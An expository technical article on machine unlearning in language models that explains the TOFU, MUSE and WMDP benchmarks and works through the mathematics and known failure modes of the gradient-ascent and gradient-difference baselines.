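# Gradient-difference and hidden-layer baselines for machine unlearning: how they work and where they fail

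## What unlearning is and how it is scored

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Most current work is on large language models. Researchers usually compare each new unlearning method with a few simple baselines, which either raise the model's error on the unwanted text or disturb the internal vectors it computes for that text.

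Privacy is one reason for unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as after they withdraw consent. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, count that right among the main legal grounds for unlearning. They also point to copyright claims, such as the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. A developer may also want to remove dangerous knowledge, without a request from any data owner, to keep a public model from helping with a bioweapon or a cyberattack. Developers train models to refuse such questions, but users find prompts that get around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without the knowledge would be safer even when refusals fail.

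These purposes may call for different depths of forgetting. A publisher might be content once the model stops reproducing its text. Ren and colleagues suggest that blocking outputs could also be enough for harmful knowledge. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, argue instead that hazardous knowledge must be removed from the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), because a determined attacker with access to the weights can recover whatever remains.

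Deleting the offending text and retraining the model is far too expensive. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) notes that training a large model takes millions of dollars' worth of data and computing, while a request may concern one person who appears in one article. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the GDPR gives a developer 30 days to fulfil a request, so steady requests would mean retraining every month. *TOFU* therefore considers only methods whose computation grows with the amount of text to forget, whatever the size of the original training data.

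The examples whose influence the developer wants to remove make up the forget set. The retain set holds examples that stand, during unlearning, for the knowledge that must stay. The ideal result is the retrained model, one that never had the forget set in its training data. Ren and colleagues write the task as

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} D(p, p^*),$$

where $p^*$ is the retrained model's distribution over outputs, $D$ is some measure of distance, and $p$ ranges over the distributions that a given method can reach. Shankar and colleagues, whose survey runs to mid-2026, found no method that matched a retrained model in the strict sense.

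A model that meets this ideal can still score well above zero on questions about the removed data. Lee and colleagues questioned two models about a set of news articles, one trained on the articles and one retrained without them, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct ones. The model trained on the articles scored 63.9. The retrained model still scored 33.1, presumably because of general knowledge and chance overlap in wording. An unlearning method that drives the score to zero has therefore overshot.

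### From a sentence to a loss

Carmen Montenegro is a novelist invented for the test data of Maini and colleagues. Given the unfinished sentence "Carmen Montenegro writes historical", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector). In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that many unlearning papers use, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and each vector has 4,096 numbers.

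The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B). Each layer first adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, then processes that vector separately. A token's vector after a layer is called its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. By the upper layers, the hidden state at "historical" depends on much more than that word. If the model learned about Carmen Montenegro in training, some of that knowledge can appear in this hidden state.

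After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at "historical" by one more matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, a raw score for how well it would fit next. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 3 for "fiction", 1 for "romance" and 0 for "poetry". Their probabilities would be about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

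Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, here $-\ln 0.844 \approx 0.17$. It would be 0 if the model were certain of "fiction", and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The loss for a longer text is the average over its tokens. Maini and colleagues count only the tokens of the answer, not those of the question.

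A gradient step lowers the loss a little. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up, and the step moves each weight the opposite way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each update moves the weights. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the three logits as the weights and set $\eta = 1$. For this loss, the gradient at each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the true one, which gives −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. Subtracting these gradients from the logits gives new logits of 3.156, 0.886 and −0.042. The probability of "fiction" rises from 0.844 to 0.874, and the loss falls from 0.17 to 0.13.

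Real models have billions of weights and need much smaller steps. Maini and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for their unlearning runs after finding that $10^{-6}$ hardly changed the weights. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, takes the same kind of step on the forget set with the sign reversed. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) computes its loss from hidden states instead of logits.

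LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to take such steps with fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the original weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains only a pair of small matrices whose product is added as a correction. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) is among the papers that use LoRA for unlearning.

### What the tests measure

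Three tests dominate the field. For the first, TOFU (the Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers for each. They then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, which means they trained existing models a little further on this small collection. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest. Since the authors are fictitious, the experimenters know that the model learned about them only from these pairs. They can also produce a retrained model with little compute, by fine-tuning the same starting model on the retain set alone.

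TOFU reports two numbers, one of which is model utility. It covers the fictional authors the model should still remember, real authors, and general facts about the world. For each of these, Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the right answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and how strongly the model favours a true answer over false ones. They combine the nine results with a harmonic mean, so a single very low result lowers the score sharply. If eight results were 0.8 and one was 0.05, the ordinary average would be 0.72 and the harmonic mean 0.30.

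Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the retrained model on questions about forgotten authors. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer, with each probability adjusted for length. For Carmen Montenegro, the reworded right answer gives her genre as historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers gives it as romance. A model that has the fact might give the right answer a probability of 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.05, for a ratio of 0.25. A model without the fact should usually have a ratio much closer to 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the p-value of that test. By the usual convention, a p-value below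 0.05 means that the two models differ detectably and the unlearning has failed.

A high p-value alone does not show that unlearning succeeded. Maini and colleagues point out that a model producing gibberish may assign equally tiny probabilities to right and wrong answers, and so may match the retrained model's ratios. Forget quality therefore means little unless model utility is reported with it.

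MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses longer and more natural text. For news, the forget set is 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles published after August 2023, and the retain set is 1.6 million tokens of other BBC articles. For books, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but retain the information in a fan wiki about them. Lee and colleagues chose starting models whose original training did not include the articles or novels, so here too they could fine-tune a retrained model for comparison.

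Two of MUSE's six criteria test what the model remembers of the forget set: whether it continues a passage word for word, and whether it answers questions about the content. A third is utility, which MUSE measures with questions on the retain set. Lee and colleagues also track how utility changes as the forget set grows to 3.3 million tokens, and as four forgetting requests arrive one after another.

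The remaining criterion, privacy leakage, penalises unlearning that goes too far. An attacker can often guess from the loss whether a text was in the training data, because the loss tends to be lower on text the model was trained on. Unlearning that stops too early leaves the loss unusually low, and unlearning that goes too far makes it abnormally high, which also reveals that the text was in the training data. Lee and colleagues measure how well such an attack separates the forget set from similar articles that were not in the training data, and set the retrained model's result as zero.

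Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe in *LUME* that much of what is in the Harry Potter novels also appears on Wikipedia and social media, so the forget set in the books half does not contain every source of the knowledge. This may partly explain the retrained model's score of 28.9 on questions about the novels.

TOFU and MUSE share a larger limitation, which is that both teach the model something by fine-tuning and then try to undo it. Knowledge acquired that way may be unusually easy to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two models that take images as well as text. It compared real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, after the models had been taught the made-up items by fine-tuning. Under identical settings, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the data, while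 knowledge from the original training faded much more slowly. Some difference is to be expected, because restoring the weights from before fine-tuning is always a nearly perfect way to remove fine-tuned knowledge and does no harm to performance outside the fine-tuning data. The evidence comes from image-and-text models, but good results on TOFU or MUSE seem likely to overstate how well a method would remove knowledge from pretraining.

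WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, avoids that problem because it works on models as their developers released them. The version that Li and colleagues settled on has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Specialists wrote them to test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge without revealing the dangerous knowledge itself. The forget set contains related papers and documents but none of the questions, so the unlearning method has to remove a whole area of knowledge using only samples of it. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit.

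A model that always picked the same letter would also score near 25%, so researchers use WMDP together with MMLU, a general test that also has four options per question and covers 57 subjects. A successful method brings the WMDP score close to chance and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. This pairing is still standard, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses it on two small open models. However, the MMLU average can hide large losses in one or two subjects.

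WMDP has no retrained model for comparison. Making one would require filtering the hazardous material out of the pretraining data and training from scratch, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Chance accuracy, 25%, has to serve as the target instead, but it is probably too low. A model trained only on ordinary biology would likely beat 25% by ruling out implausible options, just as the retrained models in MUSE score well above zero. WMDP offers no way to tell how far above chance such a model would score. Li and colleagues also caution that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since building a weapon takes more than separate facts. A low score on any of these tests shows only how the model answers under ordinary conditions. Shankar and colleagues conclude that all three tests capture suppressed behaviour well but cannot certify that the knowledge is gone.

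### Why baselines need tuning

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, a simple, well-known method tested on the same model and data. If a new method keeps model utility at 0.6, a reader needs to know how much the baseline keeps. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) still compares its method with gradient ascent, gradient difference (gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set), negative preference optimization (NPO, a gentler forget loss) and RMU, all of which date from 2024 or earlier.

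A comparison with a baseline is fair only if the baseline runs with sensible hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. A baseline can seem unable to forget if its learning rate is too low, or seem to damage the model if the rate is too high, and both errors favour the new method. Chew and colleagues compared RMU with KL minimisation, a relative of gradient difference that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. RMU won clearly at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, where KL minimisation seemed to have no effect, but KL minimisation won by a wide margin at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. When they tuned nine methods separately, plain gradient difference came first on one model and second on the other. They suspect that text-only models are less sensitive to these settings, so the effect may not be as large there.

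Careful authors now tune the methods they compare. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tries four learning rates for its baselines, and Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code library for all three tests, gave every method 27 tuning trials. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) instead blends each unlearned model's weights with the original weights until performance on the retained material is close to its old level, and only then compares how much each model has forgotten. Copying settings from an earlier paper is risky, since *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another.

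## Gradient ascent: raising the loss on the forget set

Gradient ascent (GA) is ordinary training with the sign reversed. Each step moves the weights in the direction that makes the forget set less likely:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \, \nabla L_f(w),$$

where $L_f$ is the loss on the forget set. Training software normally minimises, so in practice a developer puts a minus sign in front of the loss and minimises that. The method needs no retain set and no second model, and a step costs about as much as a step of fine-tuning.

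Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trace the method to NegGrad, a procedure for image classifiers from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019). Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, seem to have been the first to use the method on language models. They wanted to stop GPT-Neo, a family of open models, from reciting 200-token passages of its training data.

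Jang and colleagues also stopped the run once two measures had fallen to their averages on 10,000 passages outside the training data. The first was how often the model correctly predicted the next token of a passage, and the second was how much of the passage an attacker could extract by prompting the model with its beginning. A retrained model would treat the forgotten passages like any other unseen text, so these averages stand in for its scores and take less compute to obtain. The table gives their results for forgetting 32 passages at once, averaged over five random draws.

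| GPT-Neo size | Next tokens predicted correctly (%) | Nine classification tasks (accuracy, %) | Four dialogue tasks (word-overlap F1) | Passes over the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

The largest model lost very little performance. The 1.3-billion-parameter model also looks unharmed on the classification tasks, but its dialogue score fell by a quarter, so classification tasks alone can miss damage to free-form writing. Before ascent, this model perfectly reproduced the second half of a passage listing a publisher's addresses when given the first half. After ascent, it reproduced about 3% of the second half and drifted into repeating "Publishers".

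Forgetting 128 passages at once damaged models of every size, though forgetting the same passages in four groups of 32, one after another, did almost no harm. The damage also depended on the content of the passages. With the same number of training passes, forgetting eight passages from patents lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 4.5 points, while forgetting eight from the Enron emails lowered it by 0.4.

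In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) aimed instead to stop models from giving harmful answers. The usual remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs examples of good answers, many of which people have to write, while ascent needs only examples of bad ones. Yao and colleagues conceded that ascent was considered crude, but expected large language models to have enough capacity to tolerate it.

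### What one step does to the logits

The trouble with ascent is already visible in the gradient for a single token. Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$, $p_v$ its probability, and $y$ the true token. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}.$$

The first term changes only with the true token's logit, at a rate of 1. The second changes with every logit, and its derivative with respect to $z_v$ is $e^{z_v}$ divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is just $p_v$. So

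$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_y & \text{if } v = y, \\ -p_v & \text{if } v \neq y. \end{cases}$$

Ascent on the loss lowers $\log p_y$, so it moves each logit against the gradient of $\log p_y$. The true token's logit goes down by $\eta(1 - p_y)$, and every other token's logit goes up by $\eta p_v$. The other probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$, so the total increase equals the decrease.

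Suppose that after "Carmen Montenegro writes historical", a model gives "fiction" a probability of 0.90, "romance" 0.09 and "poetry" 0.01. If we again treat the logits as the weights and use a learning rate of 1, the first ascent step lowers the logit of "fiction" by 0.10 and raises those of "romance" and "poetry" by 0.09 and 0.01. Repeated steps give the following results.

| Steps taken | Probability of "fiction" | Next push on its logit | Loss |
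|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.684 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.331 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 5.70 |
| 20 | 0.000000000007 | 1.00 | 25.7 |

By the seventh step the model gives "romance" a higher probability than "fiction", and for most purposes it has forgotten the fact. But the push keeps growing toward 1 as the probability of "fiction" approaches zero, and then stays close to 1. From the tenth step on, each update lowers the logit of "fiction" by about 1 and raises that of "romance" by about 1, so the loss climbs by about 2 per step until the run ends.

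Ordinary training on the same token pushes the true logit up by $1 - p_y$, so the push shrinks as the model learns. When the model gives "fiction" a probability of 0.99, the push is only 0.01. Gradient ascent pushes the logit down by $1 - p_y$, so its push grows as the token's probability falls.

In a real model the logits are not free to move separately. They all depend on the same weights, and so do the logits for every other sentence. The gradient for the weights is

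$$\nabla_w L = \sum_v \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} \, \nabla_w z_v,$$

so a push that never fades keeps changing weights that unrelated text relies on. Many developers use the optimiser AdamW, which rescales each gradient by its recent size. With AdamW, the growth of the push probably matters less than the fact that it does not die away.

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* also argues from the same derivative that ascent is inefficient because it raises every other token in a large vocabulary. The example suggests that this depends on the token. Each of the other tokens is pushed up in proportion to its current probability, so "romance" receives nine tenths of the upward push. The push is spread thinly only where the model has no clear second choice, which may be common after the first word of a sentence and rare in the middle of a name.

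### No ceiling and no replacement answer

The loss has a minimum of 0 but no maximum, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. A model that spread its probability evenly over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$ on any text. Further ascent would raise the loss above that by making the true tokens less likely than chance.

Successful unlearning should end near the loss that a retrained model would have on the forget set. The developer seldom knows that loss, since measuring it would require the retrained model. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) describes this missing target as a basic weakness of gradient ascent. It adds that different examples seem to reach their targets at different times, so one stopping point may not suit the whole forget set.

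The objective also has no term for what the model should answer instead. In the example, "romance" becomes the top answer only because it was already the second most likely. If the second most likely token had been a line break or a stray symbol, ascent would have promoted that. Yao and colleagues had no good answers to train on, so they considered nonsense the best available outcome on harmful prompts. If the goal is to resemble a retrained model, nonsense is a failure, because a model that had never read about Carmen Montenegro would still answer in fluent English.

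Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, worked out where pure ascent ends up in linear regression, a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their objective combines ascent on the forget set with a penalty on large weights, which keeps the solution finite when the ascent is weak. In the smallest case there is one weight and one forgotten example, with input 1 and label $y$. The final prediction for that example is then

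$$-\frac{a}{1 - a}\, y,$$

where $a$ is the strength of the ascent divided by the strength of the penalty. With $a = 0.5$ and a label of $+1$, the model predicts $-1$. The retained data do not appear in the formula at all. If they imply that the right prediction is 0.8, the retrained model will predict 0.8 and the ascent model will still predict $-1$. Once $a$ reaches 1, no finite solution exists and the weight grows for ever. Developers stop long before this end point, but it is where the updates are heading.

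### The collapse, as measured

Yao and colleagues ran pure ascent on OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, using harmful questions and answers as the forget set. After about 200 batches, the loss on the forget set had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful answers. By about 1,000 batches, it responded to harmful questions with blank space or fragments of text, and it could no longer answer ordinary questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated "### Answer:" several times.

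The model still gave harmful answers at 200 batches, even though a loss of 60 suggests thorough forgetting, probably because the loss covers only the exact answers in the forget set. A model can make all of those answers extremely improbable and still give a harmful answer in different words. Zhao and colleagues found a related gap in small classifiers of handwritten digits. They used several unlearning methods to bring models to the same forget loss as a retrained model, and the resulting models still differed widely in their predictions on the forgotten digits.

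Yao and colleagues concluded that a developer should continue for three to five times as many batches after the loss has risen sharply. To protect ordinary answers, they added a term that keeps the model's predictions on normal prompts close to the original ones. Their main results include this term even in the rows labelled GA, so the milder damage in those rows does not show the effect of gradient ascent alone.

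Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tracked the decline more closely on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. Model utility quickly fell to zero, while forget quality rose and then dropped. When the task was to forget two of the 200 authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then declined sharply. When the task was to forget 10 or 20 authors, it peaked below the 0.05 threshold and then fell to a tiny fraction of that. The model's outputs turned to gibberish. Zhang and colleagues named this pattern catastrophic collapse.

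The brief rise makes sense because forget quality compares the model with a retrained one. The original model gives right answers more probability than the retrained model does. Ascent lowers that probability until it briefly comes close to the retrained model's, then keeps lowering it. A developer who had the retrained model could stop at the peak, but without it the peak is hard to find, and Zhang and colleagues saw no pattern in when it came.

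They also proved how fast the model can diverge in a simple case, where a classifier chooses between two labels using a weighted sum of its inputs. They assumed that there were no more forgotten examples than input dimensions and that the examples were nearly at right angles to one another. Under gradient ascent, the change in the model's scores on the forgotten examples then grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does in the three-token example. Under NPO, it grows only logarithmically.

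Yao and colleagues continued ascent long after Zhang and colleagues would have stopped, because the two groups had different goals. Blank output succeeds if the goal is to prevent harmful answers, but fails if the goal is to match a retrained model. The good results of Jang and colleagues look less surprising given how few updates they made. Each batch held the whole forget set, so a pass was a single update, and their largest model needed about 11. Ascent appears usable for a handful of updates on a small forget set, provided an outside measure is used to decide when to stop.

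### Does ascent reverse training?

Ascent is usually justified as a way to undo descent, but it does not do so exactly, even for a single step on a single token. Yao and colleagues describe it as the opposite operation, and Zhang and colleagues as an approximate reversal. In the previous section's worked example, one training step raised the probability of "fiction" from 0.844 to 0.874. An ascent step taken immediately afterwards lowered it only to 0.850, because the training step had made the gradient smaller.

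Later training makes the mismatch worse. Suppose a model starts at weights $w_0$ and takes one step on a forget example, with gradient $g_f$, then one on a retain example, with gradient $g_r$:

$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta\, g_f(w_0), \qquad w_2 = w_1 - \eta\, g_r(w_1).$$

A model retrained without the forget example would end at $w_0 - \eta\, g_r(w_0)$. An ascent step from $w_2$ misses that point by

$$\eta\,[\,g_f(w_2) - g_f(w_0)\,] + \eta\,[\,g_r(w_0) - g_r(w_1)\,].$$

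The first bracket arises because ascent uses the gradient at the current weights, not the one that training used. The second arises because the retain step started from weights that the forget example had already changed. Both brackets are themselves roughly proportional to $\eta$, so the total error is of order $\eta^2$, and ascent is a fair approximation after two small steps. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) used a similar expansion to derive an unlearning method that needs only one gradient. There is no reason to expect the errors to stay small over the many thousands of steps in a language model's training.

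*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that, for models trained in several stages, as language models usually are, no unlearning method can match retraining if it uses only gradients from the forget set (a "local" method) and works without knowing the order in which the model learned things. Pure ascent meets both conditions, so it cannot match retraining in general. In their survey, Shankar and colleagues similarly describe ascent as starting a new path through the space of weights instead of retracing the old one.

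### A proof that one step can work

Melamed and colleagues nevertheless proved that a single ascent step can come close to retraining. Their proof covers classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, with labels $+1$ and $-1$. It relies on a known fact about such models. If training continues long enough, the weights come to point in the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. For a linear classifier, this direction is a weighted sum of the training examples,

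$$w \approx \sum_i c_i\, y_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its label and $c_i$ a positive number. The influence of each example thus sits in a term of its own. The loss gradient for an example also points along $x_i$, so an ascent step of the right size deletes that example's term and leaves the rest alone.

A case with two examples shows that gradient ascent can recover the retrained model but can also overshoot it. The examples are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, both with label $+1$. The widest-margin classifier has weights $(1, 1)$, and a model retrained without the second example would have weights $(1, 0)$. With the exponential loss $e^{-y\, w \cdot x}$, one of the two that the proof allows, the gradient for the second example at $(1, 1)$ is $-e^{-1}$ along the second axis. An ascent step of size $e \approx 2.72$ therefore gives exactly $(1, 0)$. A smaller step leaves some of the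 second example's influence in the weights. After the full step, a second one of the same size goes to $(1, -2.72)$, and a third to about $(1, -43.9)$.

The proof requires every pair of training examples to be nearly at right angles, so that deleting one example's term barely affects how the model classifies the others. It also requires a model trained almost to its limit and the right step size for the example being deleted. Melamed and colleagues extended the result to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. A small change in the weights can switch these units on or off, so they had to prove that a slightly corrected version of the unlearned model keeps the same units active. They also extended the result to groups of examples, with a separate step size for each example.

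The condition on the angles is very strict. For the network, the inner product of any two examples (a measure of their overlap, about 1 for identical ones) can be at most $0.01/(4mn)$, where $m$ is the number of examples and $n$ the number of hidden units. With 10 examples and 100 units, the limit is 0.0000025, while random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03. The proof also shows only that the unlearned network is close to a solution that satisfies the widest-margin conditions. This is necessary for matching the retrained network but not sufficient, because several different solutions can satisfy those conditions.

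### Proofs that ascent can fail

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues start from the opposite situation, in which the forget and retain sets overlap. Their simplest result concerns a forget set drawn at random from the training data. To a retrained model these examples are just new examples, so its accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy on any test set. The probability that the two differ by $\epsilon$ or more is at most

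$$2\, e^{-2 |F| \epsilon^2},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of forgotten examples. With 1,000 of them, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. If the retrained model is right on 90% of test images, it will almost certainly be right on more than 85% of the forgotten ones. Ascent that drives accuracy on the forget set towards zero has moved away from the retrained model.

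Their main theorems treat a linear classifier with an exponential loss and a penalty on large weights. They cover ascent on the forget set combined with descent on the retain set, which is gradient difference, and do not treat pure ascent. Take a feature that always points to the correct label. In this setting its weight $w$ solves

$$w\, e^{w} = \frac{s}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $s$ is the share of training examples that have the feature. For the combined method, $s$ is the feature's share of the retain set minus its share of the forget set.

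Suppose the feature occurs in 50 of 90 retained examples and 5 of 10 examples to forget. Its share is 55% in the full data and 55.6% in the retain set, so with a penalty of 0.1, retraining should raise its weight slightly, from 1.382 to 1.387. The combined method has $s = 0.556 - 0.5 = 0.056$, which lowers the weight to 0.380. Every step towards that solution moves the weight further from its retrained value, so the original model is closer to the retrained one than any early stopping point would be. Pure ascent has the same problem here, because each of its steps also lowers the weight.

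Further training on the retain set does not always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues constructed a small nonlinear case in which four copies of a point are in the training data and the developer wants the model to forget two. Ascent on those two cancels descent on the two that should stay. The model then behaves as if all four were gone and settles on a different boundary between the classes, misclassifying the two remaining copies. That boundary is a local minimum of the loss on the retain set, so later descent cannot escape it.

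The evidence on pure ascent comes from their experiments with ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of photographs. For each setting, they compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. When the forget set contained images that influenced the model's predictions especially strongly, no setting produced any sign of unlearning. When it contained just 10 random images, a few runs appeared to succeed. Finding them required choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the comparison with the retrained models, which a developer could not do in practice.

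### Whether the proofs conflict

These results are compatible, because they assume different things about the data and the method. Melamed and colleagues assume almost no overlap between examples and allow one step of exactly the right size. The failures in the linear classifier come from overlap, and they concern the solution that training approaches after many steps on a combined objective. In the two-example case above, the forgotten example had an axis to itself, so one step removed it without affecting the other example. If a retained example had shared that axis, the same step would have harmed the model's performance on the retained example too.

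Even the result on random forget sets is consistent with the positive proof. Melamed and colleagues also showed that, for data from two overlapping clusters, one for each class, the model still classifies new points well after a correctly sized step. Such a step is much too small to make the model wrong about everything it forgot.

Neither set of proofs covers a language model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues say that their theory deals with simple models and does not rule out better behaviour in more complex ones. Still, their assumption of overlap looks much closer to text. A passage to forget and a passage to keep share grammar, common words and often a subject, so their gradients are unlikely to be close to orthogonal. The step size used by Melamed and colleagues is also a problem, because they derive it from the example's coefficient $c_i$ in the trained model, and nobody has an equivalent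 number for a paragraph in a model with billions of weights.

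## Gradient difference: adding a term for what must stay

Gradient difference (GradDiff) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It minimises

$$-L_f(w) + \lambda L_r(w),$$

where $L_r$ is the loss on the retain set and the retain weight $\lambda$ sets how much that loss counts. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the two losses, each step is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(g_f - \lambda g_r).$$

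A gradient-difference step takes about twice as much compute as a pure ascent step, because the model also has to process a batch of retain text.

Papers on language models usually credit GradDiff to Liu, Liu and Stone (2022). Their paper, *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, studies agents, such as household robots, that learn tasks in sequence and may later have to forget some of them. One standard way to protect old tasks is rehearsal, in which the agent trains on a new task and saved examples of old ones together, with a weighted loss term for each. GradDiff has the same form but reverses the sign of the first term. Liu and colleagues instead propose keeping extra models for tasks the agent may have to forget, so that forgetting can be exact. They also warn that making a model worse on the removed data does not by itself protect privacy.

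Maini and colleagues made GradDiff a standard baseline by including it in TOFU, with $\lambda = 1$. They draw one random retain example for each forget example so that compute scales with the size of the forget set. When the task is to forget 20 of the 200 authors, one pass therefore covers 400 of the 3,600 retain pairs.

Work on image classifiers calls the same idea NegGrad+. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) compared it with SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to imitate the original on the retain set and diverge from it on the forget set. In tests of removing unwanted biases, the two methods forgot the most, but NegGrad+ was less accurate on test images and less consistent than SCRUB. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) weights the retain loss by $\beta$ and the forget loss by $1-\beta$, so $\beta = 1$ gives ordinary fine-tuning and $\beta = 0$ gives pure ascent.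 In that notation, $\lambda = \beta/(1-\beta)$. NegGrad+ is still used for comparison, for example in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025).

### Retain text or the original model's outputs

A common variant replaces the retain loss with a penalty on distance from the original model's predictions. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

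$$\sum_v p^0_v \log \frac{p^0_v}{p_v},$$

where $p^0_v$ is the probability that the original model gives token $v$ and $p_v$ is the current model's. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. Maini and colleagues call this variant KL minimisation. Zhang and colleagues test both versions on TOFU and label them GA+RT (retain) and GA+KL.

The two penalties differ in the gradient they give the true token's logit, which is $p_y - 1$ for training on retain text and $p_y - p^0_y$ for the KL penalty. Suppose the original model gives the true next word of a retained sentence a probability of 0.90. At the start of unlearning, the first gradient is −0.10 and the second is 0. If ascent then lowers the probability to 0.60, the gradients become −0.40 and −0.30. Training on the text can raise the probability above 0.90, so the model may memorise the retain set more firmly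 than before. The KL penalty only pushes the probability back to 0.90, and it preserves the original model's mistakes along with its knowledge. It also requires the original model's predictions on the retain text, which means keeping a second copy of the model or storing its outputs.

### What one step does

For a small change $\Delta w$ in the weights, a loss changes by approximately its gradient's dot product with $\Delta w$. A GradDiff step has $\Delta w = \eta(g_f - \lambda g_r)$, so to first order

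$$\Delta L_r = \eta\,(g_f \cdot g_r - \lambda |g_r|^2), \qquad \Delta L_f = \eta\,(|g_f|^2 - \lambda\, g_f \cdot g_r).$$

Both contain the dot product $g_f \cdot g_r$. When it is positive, the changes that make the model forget also harm what it should keep, and the changes that protect performance on the retain set also restore what it should forget. When it is zero or negative, ascent on the forget set does not harm performance on the retain set, to first order.

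If a model has two weights, with $g_f = (3, 1)$ and $g_r = (0.2, 0.1)$, then $g_f \cdot g_r = 0.7$, $|g_f|^2 = 10$ and $|g_r|^2 = 0.05$.

| Retain weight λ | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure ascent) | +0.70η | +10.0η |
| 1 | +0.65η | +9.3η |
| 7 | +0.35η | +5.1η |
| 14 | 0 | +0.2η |
| 15 | −0.05η | −0.5η |

At $\lambda = 1$, the retain term removes only a fourteenth of the damage. Raising $\lambda$ to 14 removes all of the damage, but also 98% of the forgetting. At $\lambda = 15$, the step makes the model remember the forget set better.

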